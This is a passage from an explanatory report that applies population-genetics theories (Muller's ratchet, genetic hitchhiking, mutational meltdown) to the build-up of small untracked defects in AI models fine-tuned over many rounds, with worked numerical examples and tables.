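# Do Muller's ratchet and genetic hitchhiking explain the build-up of small defects in repeatedly fine-tuned AI models?

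## The question, and the ideas from genetics and machine learning it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that has already learned general abilities from a large body of data. Developers usually do it more than once. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude as the product of many successive rounds of training. A series of models built this way resembles a line of organisms, each descended from the one before. Muller's ratchet and genetic hitchhiking are two long-established explanations of how such lines collect small faults. Both come from population genetics, the study of how variants spread and vanish in populations.

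Suppose a company fine-tunes its code-writing model ten times over a year. Each time, its engineers train several candidates, test them on a set of programming problems and keep the one that solves the most. The score rises every time, from 52% to 71% overall. Someone then compares the first model with the tenth on a few hundred abilities that nobody had checked during the year, and finds the tenth slightly worse at Portuguese spelling, keeping to a word limit, dating historical events and responding "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. None of these losses would have stopped a release. What determines how many of them build up? Each round may have added a few, or most may have come with the two or three largest gains in score. Which of these happened affects what to expect from another ten rounds.

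In this report, a round is one cycle of further training followed by the choice of which resulting model to keep. The headline metric is the single score used to make that choice, here the share of programming problems solved. An untracked property is any ability or behaviour that plays no part in the choice. A defect is a small lasting loss, or an unwanted habit, in an untracked property, measured against an earlier model. A lineage is a chain of models or organisms, each derived from the one before.

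### What happens in a round

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment, which developers can return to later. The first and longest stage of training, on a large amount of text, produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further.

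In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts together with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or a second model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple example. The model R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and the training procedure compared each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward covered only the correctness of the final answer and its format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's output was hard to read and tended to mix English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek noticed the mixing and trained against it. The defects in the invented case are similar but smaller, and nobody was checking for them.

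Self-training combines the two methods. The model writes many answers, a filter discards the bad ones, and the rest become the examples for the next round of supervised fine-tuning.

A round ends with a choice between models because the outcome of training depends partly on luck. Training on the same data produces somewhat different models under different random seeds (the starting values for the chance elements of training) and different learning rates (the size of each adjustment). For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates and then several seeds on the best few settings. He also warns that the winner's lead may come partly from noise in the test. He says laboratories concentrate on a few key evaluations. The team that made the open model Olmo 3 chose a final checkpoint that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning over others that did better on chat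 tests.

A single headline metric is therefore a simplification. *ABot-ER* (2026), a report on a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings, describes a more careful procedure. Developers first reject checkpoints that have dropped too far on benchmarks outside the round's target, then rank the rest by how many public records they beat. Between the project's first and second rounds, the score for pointing at objects rose from 50.6 to 57.4, while scores for the other four abilities each fell by about one to three points. Because the developers measured those abilities, the losses do not count as defects under the definition used here. If they had measured only pointing, they would have seen the improvement but not the losses.

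### Ten bacteria in a dish

The genetic terms can be explained with a population of ten bacteria in a dish that has room for only ten. The bacteria divide, and ten of the offspring make up the next generation. This is clonal reproduction, in which each cell has a single parent and receives that parent's whole genome. Occasional errors in copying the genome are called mutations. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, by Baake and Gabriel, defines fitness as the average number of offspring that an individual of a given type leaves. Fitness affects the make-up of the population through the ratio of one type's fitness to another's. Selection is the resulting tendency of fitter types to become more common.

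Suppose that nine of the ten cells carry a mutation that damages an enzyme and reduces their number of offspring by 2%. Selection favours the tenth cell, which is undamaged. But if each of the ten places in the next generation goes to the offspring of a parent drawn at random, with the odds weighted by fitness, the undamaged cell has about a 34% chance of leaving no descendants, compared with 35% if it had no advantage. Change caused by this kind of chance sampling is called drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) compares it to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages although nothing selects against them. In a dish of ten million cells, a million of them undamaged, the undamaged cells would practically never all fail to leave descendants.

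Recombination is the mixing of parts from two or more parents. Suppose one cell has a damaged gene for enzyme A and another has a damaged gene for enzyme B. If each reproduces clonally, its descendants inherit the damage unless a mutation happens to reverse it. If the two cells exchange DNA, a descendant can get a working copy of one gene from each. Recombination can also separate a useful mutation from a harmful one that arose in the same cell.

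A model fine-tuned from one earlier model is clonal in this sense. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, likens retraining on one parent's output to asexual reproduction, and likens model merging, which combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, to recombination. A bacterium passes on its genes but little of what happened to it in life, whereas a checkpoint passes on everything its training put there. Lamarck proposed this kind of heredity for animals, but biologists rejected it.

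### Inheritance through weights and inheritance through data

Models can inherit from earlier versions in two ways, and the difference matters for any theory of accumulating faults. In the first, developers start training the next version from the previous version's checkpoint. Everything in the weights then passes on, including unnoticed damage, and stays until later training happens to change it. Lambert recounts that the team made Olmo 3.1 Think this way, by continuing the best reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 for another 21 days.

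Developers may instead go back to the base model and train it on text that the previous version wrote. A trait then has an obvious way to reach the next version only if it shows in that text. If the third version has lost some of its ability to spell Portuguese, but the text it writes for the fourth is all computer code, the fourth starts again with the base model's Portuguese. A habit of apologising before every answer would appear throughout the text and pass on easily. But reading the text does not reliably show what it will transmit. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which beliefs passed from model to model through data that never mentioned those beliefs.

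Roe and colleagues separated the two routes in their experiments. They gave a model a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of successors, each on the outputs of the one before. In the supervised experiments, every cycle restarted from the initial model, so only the generated data carried over from one cycle to the next. They also used preference training, which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. They ran these experiments both ways, starting each cycle either from the previous cycle's weights or from the initial model.

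Published self-training methods differ in the same way. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) contrasts ReST, which continues from the last iteration's model, with its own variant, which fine-tunes the base model afresh each time. *B-STaR* (2024) draws the same contrast between a method that continues from the previous iteration's checkpoint and STaR, an early method for training models on their own reasoning. STaR restarts from the base model each time, but according to *AdaSTaR* (2025), most of the work that builds on it lets the model accumulate changes from one iteration to the next.

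A real lineage may use both routes. DeepSeek-R1's training began with reasoning examples, some of them generated by its predecessor, R1-Zero. Later, the developers used an intermediate checkpoint to produce new examples, about 800,000 in all by Lambert's account. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that they then fine-tuned the base model on these examples instead of continuing from the checkpoint. A final stage of reinforcement learning started from the resulting weights.

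The development history in *ABot-ER* is even more complicated, and the report calls it "not a single continuation chain". The fourth round restarted from the pretrained model after the team found test material in its training data. The sixth resumed from the fourth, skipping the fifth, so the sixth model was only two trainings away from the pretrained model. Faults carried in the weights depend on the number of trainings in the unbroken chain, which can be much smaller than the number of releases or attempts counted by the version number.

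### Counting defects

Counting defects requires a list of properties, a score for each, and a threshold. Let *s*₀ be the first model's score on a property and *s*ₜ the score after *t* rounds of fine-tuning, with habits scored so that higher is better. The property has a defect if *s*₀ − *s*ₜ is at least the threshold and the drop appears again on a fresh test. The defect count is the number of listed properties that meet both conditions.

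Scores vary between runs even when the model stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. For the tests used on Olmo 3, Lambert gives standard deviations across repeated runs ranging from 0.16 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, to 1.48 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. We can use such figures to calculate how many defects would appear in a single comparison if nothing had changed. The table assumes 100 unchanged properties and normally distributed noise.

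| Noise in one test run (standard deviation) | False defects at a threshold of 1 point | At 2 points | At 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 points (MMLU, general knowledge) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.46 points (HumanEvalPlus, coding) | 6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1.48 points (GPQA) | 32 | 17 | 3 |

A one-point drop on MMLU is thus almost certainly real, but a one-point drop on GPQA is little evidence of a real decline. Averaging ten runs of each test cuts the noise to about a third but takes ten times as much compute. The number of false defects also grows in proportion to the length of the list, so 1,000 properties would give ten times the figures in the table. The number of true defects would grow at the same rate if the longer list covered the same kinds of ability in the same proportions.

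Raising the threshold for counting a defect removes small true defects along with false ones. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100, which they chose to stay above the noise in the language model's scoring. That threshold is sensible for large shifts in personality, but it would probably find no defects in the invented coding model.

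The count also depends on how finely one divides the properties. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on mathematical data, its score on a mathematics test fell by 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%. Yet 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. Treating the whole test as one property would therefore record a single loss and hide some of the losses on individual questions, because gains on other questions offset them.

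*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting question by question, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. It also subtracts the changes that guessing would produce. On questions with four options, a model that guesses blindly will appear to forget about 19 questions in every 100 between one test and the next, because it has a one-in-four chance of being right the first time and a three-in-four chance of being wrong the second. The paper divides 12 public benchmarks into nearly 100 subject areas, which shows how quickly a list can grow without any new test.

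One fault can also lower many scores. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised for coding answer a question about a president and then run on into computer code, which made the intended answer hard to extract. That single defect could lower the score in every subject on the list. A model can also get a question wrong without having lost the knowledge. The number of defects counted depends on the list, the threshold and the number of repeated tests, so two models, or two stages of one lineage, are comparable only when all three are the same. It also helps to check whether the losses share a cause.

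### The two proposed explanations

Darwin remarked that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) start from that sentence in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and use "trait hitchhiking" for any trait that reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens although the reward does not explicitly target it. The term includes harmless and even welcome changes, but the explanations examined here concern only harmful ones.

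In the Muller's ratchet explanation, training keeps adding small random faults, and the lineage eventually loses its least damaged version by chance. Without recombination, the lineage cannot rebuild that version, so defects accumulate with the number of rounds, even if no round improves the model.

According to the hitchhiking explanation, developers keep a model because it has a beneficial change, called the driver. They also keep any harmful changes, called passengers, that are in the same weights, so defects enter the lineage along with improvements.

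## Muller's ratchet: how harmful mutations build up without recombination

The geneticist Hermann Muller described the process in 1964. He wrote that an asexual population contains "a kind of ratchet mechanism", because no line can ever carry fewer harmful mutations than the least burdened line already does. (A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns only one way.) Joseph Felsenstein named it Muller's ratchet in 1974 and complained that theorists had "unjustly ignored" it. He did not try to calculate its speed, and John Haigh made the first mathematical model in 1978.

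Bad luck can wipe out the most damaged individuals as easily as the least damaged ones, an objection students often raise, according to the textbook chapter *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* (IU Libraries Publishing). But new mutations in slightly less damaged individuals soon replace the most damaged ones. Without recombination, only a back mutation, which exactly reverses an earlier mutation, can replace the least damaged individuals, and back mutations are rare.

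### Haigh's model

*The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population* (Haigh, 1978) models a clonal population of constant size *N*. Each newborn acquires *U* new harmful mutations on average. The number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, so a fraction e^(−*U*) of newborns acquire none. Each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the harm done by one mutation (in the defect count above, *s* was a test score), so an individual with *k* mutations has fitness (1 − *s*)^*k*. There are no back mutations.

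Selection lowers the average number of mutations per individual and new mutations raise it. In a very large population the two come into balance, and a short calculation shows where. Suppose the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with average *θ*. Selection reduces the average to *θ*(1 − *s*) and leaves the distribution Poisson. Mutation then adds *U*. The population stays the same from one generation to the next if *θ*(1 − *s*) + *U* = *θ*, which means that *θ* = *U*/*s*. In a Poisson distribution with this average, a fraction e^(−*U*/*s*) of individuals have no mutations at all. The number of clean individuals is therefore

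*n*₀ = *N* × e^(−*U*/*s*)

In a population of 1,000,000 with *U* = 0.1, roughly one newborn in ten acquires a new mutation. If each mutation reduces fitness by 2%, the average individual carries five mutations and about 6,700 individuals carry none. If each reduces fitness by only 1%, the average individual carries ten and about 45 carry none. Milder mutations survive longer in the population, so more of them accumulate in each genome. Average fitness is the same in both cases, about 90.5% of a mutation-free individual's, so it does not reveal that one population has 150 times as many mutation-free members as the other.

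### How a click happens

In the population with *s* = 0.01, the 45 clean individuals each leave about 1.105 offspring on average, because their fitness is about 1.105 times the population average. About 90.5% of those offspring acquire no new mutation, so each clean parent leaves an average of one clean offspring. The fitness advantage only just offsets the loss to mutation, so the size of the clean class drifts up and down by chance, typically by about seven individuals per generation.

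Suppose bad luck cuts the class from 45 to 30. The rest of the population has hardly changed, so average fitness is at first the same and the 30 have no extra advantage to restore their numbers. With fewer clean parents, fewer individuals with one mutation are born, then fewer with two, and eventually the shortage reaches the bulk of the population, where individuals carry around ten mutations each. Average fitness then falls slightly, which gives the clean individuals an extra advantage.

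This help comes too late if the last clean individual has already died without clean offspring. The best individuals then have one mutation each. Their class normally has about 450 members, ten times as many as the clean class, partly because clean parents keep adding mutated offspring to it. Without those parents, it shrinks to about 45, and the average number of mutations rises from ten to eleven. This is one click of the ratchet. The new best class is as small as the old one and can disappear in the same way.

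The textbook chapter describes one of Haigh's simulations, in which 100,000 individuals acquired an average of 0.2 harmful mutations each per generation, and each mutation reduced fitness by 2%. The formula predicts about five individuals without harmful mutations. The ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations, and the class with the fewest mutations had five members at both the start and the end.

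### Why 45 clean individuals are too few

Haigh considered *n*₀ the most important quantity. He concluded that mutations accumulate very slowly if it is 25 or more, and faster than a natural population could plausibly bear if it is below one. A class of 45 is not safe, although by this rule it should be fairly safe. Neher and Shraiman (2012) explain in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* that the speed of the ratchet also depends on how long selection takes to respond when the clean class shrinks.

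The delay is roughly (1/*s*) × ln(*U*/*s*) generations, or 80 generations when *s* = 0.02 and 230 when *s* = 0.01. During that time, drift typically changes the size of the class by about the square root of the product of *n*₀ and the delay. This is about 740 individuals for the class of 6,700, or a tenth of the class. For the class of 45, it is about 100 individuals, more than the class contains, so the class will often vanish before selection can restore it.

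The product *n*₀*s* reflects both the size of the class and the speed of selection. Clicks are frequent when it is around one or less and rare when it is much greater than one. Simulations in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2026) show how far Haigh's rule can mislead. Each simulated population had 10,000 individuals, with *U* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.01, which gives about 183 clean individuals but an *n*₀*s* of only 1.8. Within 2,000 generations, the ratchet had clicked at least once in 942 of the 1,000 populations.

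For products well above one, Neher and Shraiman give the average time between clicks, in generations, as

*T* ≈ 2.5*ζ* / (*αs*√(*n*₀*s*)) × e^(*αn*₀*s*)

The factor *α* describes how strongly selection opposes a loss of clean individuals, and *ζ* describes how widely their number normally fluctuates. Both depend only on the ratio *U*/*s*. The next table applies the theory to the population of 1,000,000 with *U* = 0.1.

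| Harm per mutation, *s* | Average mutations per individual | Clean individuals, *n*₀ | *n*₀*s* | Expected time between clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 135,000 | 6,800 | practically unlimited |
| 0.02 | 5 | 6,700 | 135 | over 10^30 generations |
| 0.01 | 10 | 45 | 0.45 | probably a few hundred generations |
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | shorter still |

The estimate for *s* = 0.01 is rough, because the formula does not hold when the clean class has no time to settle between clicks. In Haigh's simulation, which had the same ratio of *U* to *s*, the ratchet clicked about once in 100 generations. Clicks should be less frequent here, because the mutations are milder and the clean class is larger. In the last row, the balance that Haigh's formula describes cannot exist because it would require a clean class of 0.002 individuals, and the population's best members always carry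 several mutations.

### What remains hard to compute

Earlier theorists treated *α* as a constant between 0.5 and 0.6. Neher and Shraiman found that it falls from about 0.8 to 0.3 as *U*/*s* rises from 1 to 30, because the delay gets longer. Because *α* is in the exponent, changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the expected wait by about 700,000 when *n*₀*s* is 135. Neher and Shraiman had no formula for *α* and computed it numerically, by searching for the most probable way for the clean class to shrink to nothing. The resulting click rates agreed well with simulations that each ran for 100 million generations, although approximations elsewhere in the formula can make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about two.

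Heinzel and colleagues write that a formula for the ratchet's exact rate still "seems out of reach". They believe that the ratchet settles to a constant long-run rate but know of no proof. They proved how the expected size of the clean class changes over a fixed period in a large population. When extended to longer periods and larger values of *U*/*s*, their result implies that the class is smaller than Haigh's figure by a fraction of about 0.69/(*n*₀*s*). The shortfall is half a per cent when *n*₀*s* is 135 and 38% when it is 1.8. This extension depends on an assumption that they could not verify, but their simulations of first clicks fitted it.

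Mathematicians have proved more about a simplified "tournament" ratchet, in which selection depends on which of two individuals has fewer mutations but not on how many fewer. Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger (2025), in *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model*, proved that when clicks are rare enough, they follow a Poisson process in the limit of large populations. A click is then equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one happened. If the standard ratchet behaves the same way, a long period without clicks does not show that the ratchet has stopped.

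### Which mutations do the most lasting damage

The most dangerous mutations are mild enough to escape selection fairly often but harmful enough for their combined effect to matter. A mutation that kills its carrier disappears at once. Selection barely affects mutations that each reduce fitness by one part in a million, so they build up at nearly the full rate *U*. But with *U* = 0.1, a lineage needs 100,000 generations to accumulate 10,000 of them, and together they reduce its fitness by only 1%.

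Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, measured this by simulating populations until they died out. With room for eight individuals and one new mutation per hundred newborns, the average time to extinction was about 20,800 generations when each mutation reduced survival by 46%. It fell to 2,600 generations at 28% and 1,300 at 10%, then rose to 5,600 at 1%. Selection works better in larger populations, so the mutations that do the most damage to them are milder. Their approximation for large populations predicts the most damage from mutations that reduce survival by about 0.6% when *N* = 1,000,000 and *U* = 0.1, although they checked it only against simulations of up to 500 individuals.

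Gabriel and colleagues also considered harmful mutations that selection within the lineage does not act on. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own small genomes and usually pass from one parent without recombination. A mutation that weakens the cell without affecting how fast the mitochondrion itself multiplies is neutral among the mitochondria in that cell, so it spreads or vanishes purely by drift. Such mutations become universal in the lineage at the rate they arise, however many mitochondria each cell contains. With one new mutation per 100 to 1,000 generations, they expect an individual mitochondrial lineage to die out within a few hundred to several thousand cell generations. Selection between whole organisms can still favour the less damaged lineages. Untracked properties of an AI model are similar, since they don't affect which model the developers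 keep.

### What slows or stops the ratchet

The clean class grows in proportion to the population, and the expected time between clicks grows roughly exponentially with the size of the clean class. With *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, a population of 100 million would have about 4,500 clean individuals instead of 45. This would raise *n*₀*s* from 0.45 to 45 and make clicks extremely rare.

Population size gives much less protection when nearly every newborn acquires a mutation. Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993), in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, used *U* = 1 and *s* = 0.025 as typical values, for which Haigh's formula gives a mutation-free fraction of about four in a billion billion. In their simulations, selection kept out 42% of new mutations in a population of 100 and 67% in a population of 10,000. At such mutation rates, the best class usually disappears because all its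 offspring mutate rather than because it has none. If the class has five members, the chance that five offspring all mutate is at least 15 times the chance that the five members leave no offspring. When *U* = 0.1, the chance that all five offspring mutate is about 800 times smaller than the chance that the members leave none.

Temporary drops in population size also speed up the ratchet. The textbook chapter describes simulations by Steve Howard and Curtis Lively in which parasites attacked whichever clone had become common. Each outbreak reduced the clone to a small number and left fewer of its least damaged members. The clone's numbers fell lower each time, until it died out.

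Recombination can rebuild a clean genome from two damaged ones, and a little of it may be enough to stop harmful mutations from building up. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models plants that usually make seeds without fertilisation. Without any recombination, the population lost its least damaged class of plants once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the model. With 6% recombination, that class was restored within a single generation cycle.

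But recombination can repair a damaged gene only if an intact copy still exists. After a click of the ratchet, every individual carries at least one harmful mutation, but not necessarily the same one, so an exchange can still produce a genome with no harmful mutations. Once the same mutation has spread to every individual (fixation), no living member of the population has the intact gene. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds that recombination cannot then reverse the damage unless DNA from dead cells lasts long enough for living cells to take it up.

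Back mutations reverse harmful mutations, but they have little effect on the ratchet unless they are about as common as the harmful ones. Compensatory mutations restore lost fitness through a change elsewhere in the genome. There are usually many more ways to compensate for a harmful mutation than to reverse it exactly, and with enough compensatory mutations a population can reach a balance at which its fitness stops falling.

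### A limited number of things to damage

Haigh's model assumes that a genome never runs out of places for harmful mutations, but real genomes are finite. In *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet*, Schoenmeyr and Wilke gave each individual a fixed number of sites, each either intact or damaged. When the best individuals already have some damaged sites, fewer intact ones remain for new mutations to hit. More of their offspring therefore escape new damage, the best class grows, and the next click takes longer. In one simulation, a population lost 70% of its genes in the first 1,000 generations and only another 10% in the next 100,000, with hardly any clicks in the last 50,000.

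Suppose the population with *s* = 0.01 has 1,000 sites, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of damage per generation. At first the best class has about 45 members. It grows to about 900 after 300 clicks and about 6,700 after 500, when *n*₀*s* is 67. By then the ratchet has practically stopped, and half of the sites are still intact in the best individuals.

How much damage builds up depends on the mutation rate per site divided by the harm done by one mutation. In an infinite population without back mutations, this ratio equals the average share of damaged sites, as long as it is below one. If it is above one, every site eventually becomes damaged. In the finite populations that Schoenmeyr and Wilke simulated, the number of intact sites hardly depended on genome length once damage was extensive. A genome of 2,000 sites would therefore end up with about as many intact sites as one of 1,000, and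 about 1,000 more damaged ones.

A population without back mutations would in theory still lose every site if it lasted forever, but the wait soon becomes unrealistically long. A more serious problem is that after 500 clicks, the best individuals in the example above have only 0.7% of the fitness of a clean one. The ratchet stops at this point only because the model keeps the population at 1,000,000, however unfit its members become.

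### Mutational meltdown

Lynch and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model each adult produces *R* offspring, which survive with probability (1 − *s*)^*n* if they carry *n* mutations. If more survive than the habitat can hold, chance deaths remove the excess. A new clone starts from one individual without mutations. Its descendants are nearly identical at first, so selection has few differences to act on and mutations build up quickly. As differences develop, selection removes more mutations and the rate of accumulation slows to a steady level.

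The population stays at full size as long as adults leave at least one surviving offspring each, on average. With ten offspring per adult, that requires a survival rate of at least 10%. When each mutation reduces survival by 2.5%, individuals fall below this rate once they carry about 91 mutations. A habitat with room for 1,000 adults then holds fewer. Drift is stronger and selection weaker in a smaller population, so the next mutations accumulate faster and reduce the population further. Lynch and colleagues call this feedback, which ends in extinction, a mutational meltdown.

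Higher fertility delays the meltdown, but raising it from 10 to 100 offspring per adult only doubles the number of mutations that the population can tolerate, from about 91 to 182. In simulations with one new mutation per newborn, increasing the habitat's capacity from 32 to 2,048 individuals lengthened the average time to extinction by only about 50%. The time typically varied between repeated simulations by less than 10% of the average. At much lower mutation rates, the time to extinction grows in proportion to population size.

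Very fertile populations can escape the ratchet if each additional mutation does more harm than the last, because selection acts strongly against the most damaged individuals. With the same mutation rate and harm, about 109 offspring per adult would be enough. But that calculation assumes all mutations are equally harmful. If some have effects close to zero, they continue to accumulate and the protection largely disappears.

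The theory has trouble explaining why some lineages have survived. The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces asexually, and *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* finds that the ratchet would have driven it extinct by now under a range of realistic values for its mutation rate and other quantities. Mitochondria, and the chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis in plants, are even harder to explain because they have lasted for about a billion years under conditions that seem ideal for the ratchet. Lynch and colleagues suggest that they survive because their genomes tolerate so little damage. Animal mitochondria, for example, have only one copy of many essential genes and have lost the genes for some kinds of repair. A mutation is therefore more likely to be severe enough for selection to eliminate it before it spreads.

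## Hitchhiking: how a beneficial mutation carries harmful ones with it

Haigh's model of the ratchet contains no beneficial mutations. Four years before he published it, he and the biologist John Maynard Smith studied what happens to the rest of a genome when a beneficial mutation spreads. In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974), they wrote that a variant "can get a lift in frequency" from selection on its neighbour.

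Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, recalls that Maynard Smith and Haigh wanted to explain why surveys of proteins had found only slightly more genetic variation in common species than in rare ones, although drift should remove variation much more slowly from large populations. Maynard Smith realised that every beneficial mutation that takes over a population also removes variation near it in the genome, and that large populations lose more variation this way because they produce more beneficial mutations. Charlesworth doubts that this accounts for the protein surveys, but the calculation became the basis for later work on hitchhiking.

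Suppose a gene has two equally good versions, A and a. A beneficial mutation arises once, elsewhere in the genome of an individual with version a. As that individual's descendants take over, a spreads with them. Version A can survive only if recombination moves it into a genome that has the beneficial mutation. The fraction of A's original frequency that remains at the end is approximately

(*c*/*b*) × ln *N*

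Here *b* is the advantage of the beneficial mutation, *N* is the population size, and *c* is the recombination rate between the two genes (the proportion of offspring that inherit them from different parents). With *N* = 1,000,000, *b* = 1% and *c* = 0.01%, the formula gives 14% and the exact calculation 13%. At five times that recombination rate, A ends at half its original frequency.

In a clonal population *c* is zero, so A disappears completely, however far its gene is from the beneficial mutation. Bacterial geneticists had already seen this effect in 1951. According to Charlesworth, the frequency of neutral genetic markers in their cultures changed suddenly whenever a beneficial mutation spread, and they called this periodic selection.

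### Selection on whole genomes

A harmful mutation can spread in the same way if it reduces fitness by less than the driver increases it. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 5% arises in a cell that already has one that lowers it by 1%. The cell's descendants inherit both, so they have a net advantage of about 4%. They will usually outcompete a rival clone with a 3% driver and no harmful mutations. Selection cannot keep the gain and discard the loss, because no cell has the beneficial mutation without the harmful one.

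Harmful mutations can also eliminate a beneficial one. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% will almost certainly disappear if it arises in a cell with a 2% handicap, although it would have been useful in a cell without that handicap. Geneticists call both this effect and hitchhiking Hill–Robertson interference. Tilk, Tkachenko and colleagues (2022) explain in *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference* that without recombination, selection must act on entire genomes rather than individual mutations.

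### How often passengers become permanent

*Deleterious passengers in adapting populations* (Good and Desai, 2014) calculates how often a harmful mutation spreads to every member of a clonal population with the help of a driver. As before, *N* is the population size, *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per newborn, and *s* is how much each one reduces fitness. *V* is the average number of new beneficial mutations per newborn, and *b* is how much each one increases fitness.

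A passenger can join a driver in two ways. In passenger-first hitchhiking, the driver arises in a cell that already has the harmful mutation. In driver-first hitchhiking, the driver arises in a clean cell, an early descendant acquires a harmful mutation, and that descendant's branch replaces the clean one by luck. Such a replacement is likely only while the driver's clone is small, because a damaged branch has little chance of replacing thousands of clean copies.

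Most beneficial mutations also vanish by chance while they are rare. Each has a probability of only about 2*b* of taking over, so successful drivers occur at a rate of

*D* = 2*NVb*

per generation. If they are rare enough that each finishes spreading before the next begins, harmful mutations become universal at a rate of

*P* = *U* × (1 − *s*²/*b*²) / (1 + *s*/*D*)

The numerator falls to zero as the passenger's harm approaches the driver's benefit, because a passenger that does more harm than the driver does good cannot spread with it. The denominator reflects how long harmful mutations last. Selection removes a mutation that lowers fitness by *s* in roughly 1/*s* generations. If drivers arrive much more often than that, many harmful mutations are still present when the next driver appears, and they become universal almost as often as neutral ones. If *s* equals *D*, they do so half as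 often. A larger *b* therefore helps passengers spread by making successful drivers more frequent and by letting each driver offset more harm.

When *s* is zero, *P* equals *U*, with or without drivers. Harmful mutations that do not affect reproduction, like the mitochondrial ones described earlier, therefore build up at the same average rate in both cases. Drivers change only the timing, so that these mutations become universal in batches, each time a driver takes over.

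The number of passengers per successful driver is *P*/*D*, which is about *U*/(*s* + *D*) when passengers are much weaker than drivers. The table applies these formulas to harmful mutations that each reduce fitness by 0.01% and drivers that each raise it by 1%. It assumes that one newborn in a billion has a new beneficial mutation and one in 100,000 has a new harmful one. The middle columns compare harmful mutations with neutral ones, which become universal at the full rate *U*.

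| Population size | Average wait between drivers (generations) | Rate by drift alone, relative to neutral | Rate by hitchhiking, relative to neutral | Passengers per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 31% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | under 0.001% | 2% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | practically zero | 17% | 8 |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | practically zero | 67% | 3 |

A population of 100,000 is too large for these harmful mutations to become universal by drift, and it adapts too slowly for many of them to hitchhike. Larger populations accumulate more of them per generation because they have more drivers. But each driver carries fewer, because harmful mutations have had less time to build up since the previous driver. The bottom row is only approximate, because a driver takes about 2,400 generations to spread through the population, nearly half the average wait for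 the next driver.

In still larger populations, or where beneficial mutations are more common, many drivers spread at once in competing clones. A clone then usually needs several drivers to win. Good and Desai found that its fate depends on a period of about

*T* = (1/*b*) × ln(*b*/*V*)

generations, and that passengers become universal at a rate of roughly *U* × e^(−*sT*). With *b* = 1% and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 newborns, *T* is about 690 generations. Mutations that cost 0.1% then become universal half as often as neutral ones, and those that cost 0.5% about 3% as often. Population size does not appear in either formula, so making the population larger still gives hardly any further protection.

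### How far passengers slow adaptation

Harmful mutations slow adaptation by reducing the advantage of drivers that arise in the same cells. When drivers are rare, the mutations that interfere most are harmful enough to cancel a driver's benefit completely. They are present in a fraction *U*/*s* of the population, so if *U* = 0.0001 and the harm and benefit are both 1%, about one driver in a hundred is lost. These mutations almost never spread to the whole population. The harmful mutations that do are much milder and barely slow the drivers. When many drivers compete at once, the mutations that interfere most are about as harmful as typical passengers.

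Good and Desai applied their theory to laboratory yeast, using measured effects of beneficial and harmful mutations and a population of about 100,000. They estimated that harmful mutations would begin to slow adaptation only at a rate of about one per 100 new cells, roughly ten times the yeast's total mutation rate. So harmful mutations could build up in such a population while its fitness rose almost as fast as it would without them. The calculation assumes that harmful mutations have a small overall effect, and it leaves out those that accumulate through the ratchet.

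### The tug-of-war in tumours

Tumour cells divide without recombination, and a few mutations that speed up their growth (drivers) appear among thousands that do not (passengers). McFarland, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of deleterious passenger mutations on cancer progression*, simulated tumours in which each driver raised a cell's rate of division by about 10% and each harmful passenger lowered it by about 0.1%. They assumed that a mutation could produce a driver at about 700 positions in the genome and a harmful passenger at 5 million. The death rate rose with the number of cells, so a tumour grew only if its cells became fitter.

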